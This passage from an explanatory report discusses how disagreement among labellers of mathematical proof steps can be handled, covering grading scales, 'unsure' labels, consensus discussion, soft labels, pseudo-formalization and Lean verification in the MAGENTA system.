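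The disagreement returns when someone converts the grades into pass or fail. *The Open Proof Corpus* passes proofs that would earn 5 points out of 7, while Mahdavi and colleagues required 6 when they converted another set of grades. A scale from 0 to 7 also gives graders seven boundaries to disagree about instead of one. Two graders can both be "conservative" while one gives a proof 1 point and the other gives it 3.

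Evidence from automatic graders is mixed on whether a finer scale helps. Two earlier studies found that models chose the best of several proofs more reliably with a seven-point scale than with a pass or fail verdict. Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent advantage, although one of their two test sets had only 29 problems. The finer scale did help find the best of the incorrect proofs.

Marking schemes can also reduce bias against unfamiliar methods. *QED-Nano* and *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) instruct graders to match the steps of a valid alternative method to equivalent points in the scheme. But someone has to write a scheme for every problem, and a scheme may not make a model much better at judging. In one test by Mahdavi and colleagues, adding a scheme raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct only from 22.9% to 24.5%.

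### An "unsure" label that leads to a better rule

OpenAI planned to revise its instructions when labellers marked steps "Unsure", but labellers rarely used that mark. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) proposes that, before the main work starts, labellers read the instructions and look for examples that the instructions leave ambiguous. The person running the project labels some of these examples, and the software adds them to the instructions. Labellers then work on a sample, and if the quality is too low, the process starts again.

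For instance, a labeller might be unsure about the step "x² = 9, so x = 3" in a problem where x is a length, and submit it for a decision. If the project accepts the step because a length can't be −3, every later labeller sees that decision, which removes the disagreement for similar steps. Dropping the "unsure" steps only hides the disagreement, because the rule is no clearer.

Labellers use an "unsure" label only when they have doubts, and none of the four labellers in the symmetry example had any. A project should therefore also review steps on which confident labellers disagree. It should offer separate options for "I can't follow the mathematics" and "The rule doesn't cover this", because the first requires a different labeller and the second requires a better rule.

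The main drawback of revising a rule is that earlier labels become out of date. If a project changes its rule after labelling 5,000 steps, it has to recheck the affected labels or record which version of the rule each label follows. Revising the rule during a pilot, as Yeadon and colleagues did, therefore takes less work.

### Discussion to consensus

Discussion works well when a labeller has overlooked something. In the symmetry example, C would probably change her mind as soon as B worked out the value at a = 3, b = c = 0.

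For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts independently graded 48 solutions from 0 to 7 and wrote a justification for each grade. They then discussed their disagreements and recorded one grade per solution. The published agreement figures rightly come from the independent grades, because agreement is automatically perfect once the experts have settled on a single grade.

If the rule is unclear, discussion hides the disagreement without resolving it. B and D might agree to read "by symmetry" literally, while another pair agrees to read it charitably. The more confident labeller may also win the discussion, and that will usually be the stricter one if labellers resemble the mathematicians Inglis and colleagues surveyed.

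Labellers can prevent some of this by writing down why they changed a label. A note such as "we decided to require a reason" records a decision that should be added to the rule, unlike "I missed the minus sign", which records a mistake. The process requires at least two labels per step plus time for discussion, which is practical for 48 solutions but not for hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Keeping every label

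A project can also keep all the labels for a step instead of choosing one. Jacovi and colleagues did this for the low-agreement answers they removed from REVEAL's main test. They published 847 steps with the individual labels and reasons.

Developers could also train a process reward model on the share of labellers who chose each label. If two of five labellers mark a step correct, the model's target probability for "correct" is 0.4, whereas a majority vote would make it 0. This doesn't reduce disagreement, but it preserves it in the training data.

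The spread preserves labellers' mistakes too. If one of five labellers misreads a sound step, the target becomes 0.8, even though the step isn't open to dispute. Training on the spread also makes scores harder to interpret. If the model learned the shares exactly, a solution with three terse steps, each acceptable to three of five labellers, would score 0.6³, or about 0.22. Another solution could get about the same score because of one step that nearly every labeller considers wrong.

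Separate questions reduce this problem, because a project can keep the spread of answers to "Is enough written out?" and settle on one answer to "Is the claim true?" But the project still has to pay for several labels per step, and Kohli's results suggest that five may be too few to estimate the spread well.

### Pseudo-formalization

Labellers may also disagree because a solution doesn't make clear what a step assumes or what exactly it claims. A fully formal proof would remove the doubt, but formalizing research mathematics can take months or years. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a compromise in ordinary mathematical language. Language models carry out every stage:

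1. A model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. It must not repair or strengthen anything.
2. A model compares the modules with the original and sends back any that change its meaning.
3. A model checks each module separately, assuming that the results it cites from other modules are correct.
4. A model receives all the complaints and a description of how strict to be, and decides which complaints are errors in the original proof.

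The symmetry step might become this module:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premises | a, b and c are non-negative and add up to 3. Swapping any two of them leaves ab + bc + ca unchanged. |
| Conclusion | ab + bc + ca is largest at a = b = c. |
| Argument | By symmetry. |

The weakness is now easier to see, because the module's only premise about ab + bc + ca is that swapping leaves it unchanged.

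Rewriting a step can settle what it claims but not how much justification it needs. The user decides that in the fourth stage by choosing how strict to be. When Barkallah and colleagues had that stage treat every complaint as an error, the method did worse on Hard2Verify than a model that read the whole solution. Many of the complaints were evidently minor or came from the rewriting.

The researchers also tested the method on research-level proofs that First Proof's specialists had refereed. Precision is the share of errors reported by the method that matched one the referees had found, and recall is the share of errors found by the referees that the method also found. The baseline is a model that reads the whole proof and lists the errors in it.

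| Method, one run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-formalization | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Baseline | 0.76 | 0.54 |

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test has only 16 proofs containing 24 errors. The recall figures correspond to about 16 and 13 errors, a difference of about three. Only three of the proofs are correct, too few to show how often the method raises false alarms on sound work. The same model, GPT-5.5, ran both methods, compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which reported errors matched that list. The test also left out proofs on which referees disagreed about the overall verdict, so it can't show how the method handles the most disputed ones.

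The results on Hard2Verify, which has 200 proofs, are more substantial. With eight runs each, the two methods found about the same share of the errors, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. A step counted as wrong if any run flagged it, so adding runs makes the check stricter.

The method is expensive because a typical competition solution becomes about ten modules, each of which needs a separate check. Dropping the comparison with the original cut the cost by roughly a quarter and made the results only slightly worse. That may be reasonable for an automatic checker, but it would be risky when labellers disagree, because they need to know that they are judging what the writer wrote.

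### What a Lean proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which a computer can check every inference. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the assumptions in the statement. Labellers can still disagree about whether the formal statement matches the original claim and whether the original text justified that claim.

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has to deal with both problems. One language model solves a problem in ordinary language, another translates the problem and answer into a Lean statement, and a third writes a proof for Lean to check. Before the proof is written, a "statement judge", also a language model, checks whether the translation is faithful.

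In a test on 30 competition problems, the system without its statement judge had accepted proofs for 11, and 5 of those had the wrong answer. With the judge, it had accepted proofs for 19, all with the right answer. Lean made no error in the five cases with wrong answers. In three of them, the formal statement was weaker than the problem or had the answer built in.

A rejection by Lean is also ambiguous, because the mathematics may be wrong or the code may be faulty. Magenta uses an "error judge" to decide which. If the judge attributes the rejection to the mathematics, the system solves the problem again; otherwise, it keeps the solution and rewrites only the Lean proof.

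One problem asks how many functions from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} onto itself return every number to its starting point after six applications. The first solution misread six applications as seven and gave the answer 1. The Lean translation correctly kept six, so the statement was false and could not be proved. The error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the second solution reached the correct answer, 396. If the translation had also changed six to seven, the statement would have been true, and Lean could have accepted a proof of it even though it was about a different problem.

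The second solution also shows why an accepted proof can't replace step labels. It divides the functions into eight types, counts each type and adds the counts. The Lean proof instead checks all 720 possible functions, so it confirms the total but none of the eight counts. If the solution had made one count 10 too high and another 10 too low, the same Lean proof would still have confirmed 396, but a labeller would have to mark both counts wrong.

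For problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, Leang and colleagues added another check for gaps between the written solution and the formal proof. A language model compares the two and returns "incomplete_proof" if they don't support the same conclusion. This check is useful, but it again depends on a judgement about what the text establishes, which can't be checked in Lean.

Lean is therefore most useful when labellers disagree about whether a precise claim is true. It could confirm that n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but labellers would still have to decide whether a solution may state this without proof. Translating a claim into Lean can also take a lot of work. In an analysis of the 30 problems, the statement judge rejected as unfaithful about two-thirds of the statements that Lean could read.

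### Agreement by arbitrary choice

One objection to detailed rules is that they can increase agreement by making arbitrary choices. Whether a theorem has a Wikipedia article, for example, has little to do with whether a proof that cites it is sound. If a rule rejected every step longer than twenty words, labellers would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be useless. High agreement shows that labellers can apply a rule consistently, but not that the rule identifies errors.

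If a labelling rule leaves a choice open, each labeller makes it privately, and nobody else can examine it. Stating the choice in the rule lets others inspect and change it. For example, Leang and colleagues instruct the error judge to blame the code whenever the evidence is ambiguous. This default can waste effort on proofs of false claims, while the opposite default would discard good solutions because of faulty code. Anyone who prefers the opposite can change that line of the published instructions and compare the results.

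The reply is convincing as long as the choice remains easy to change. If labellers record which clause decided each label, a project that drops the Wikipedia test has to review only the labels that depended on it. Without that record, it may have to review every step marked wrong.

Training a model on the labels can make the choice harder to reverse. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a model on the same human verdicts with either lenient or strict instructions. Before training, a much larger share of the proofs the model accepted were correct when it had the strict instructions. After training, the shares were similar, at 54.0% for lenient and 49.7% for strict. The verdicts seem to have affected the model's strictness more than the instructions did, so editing the instructions later may not undo an arbitrary choice learned from the labels.
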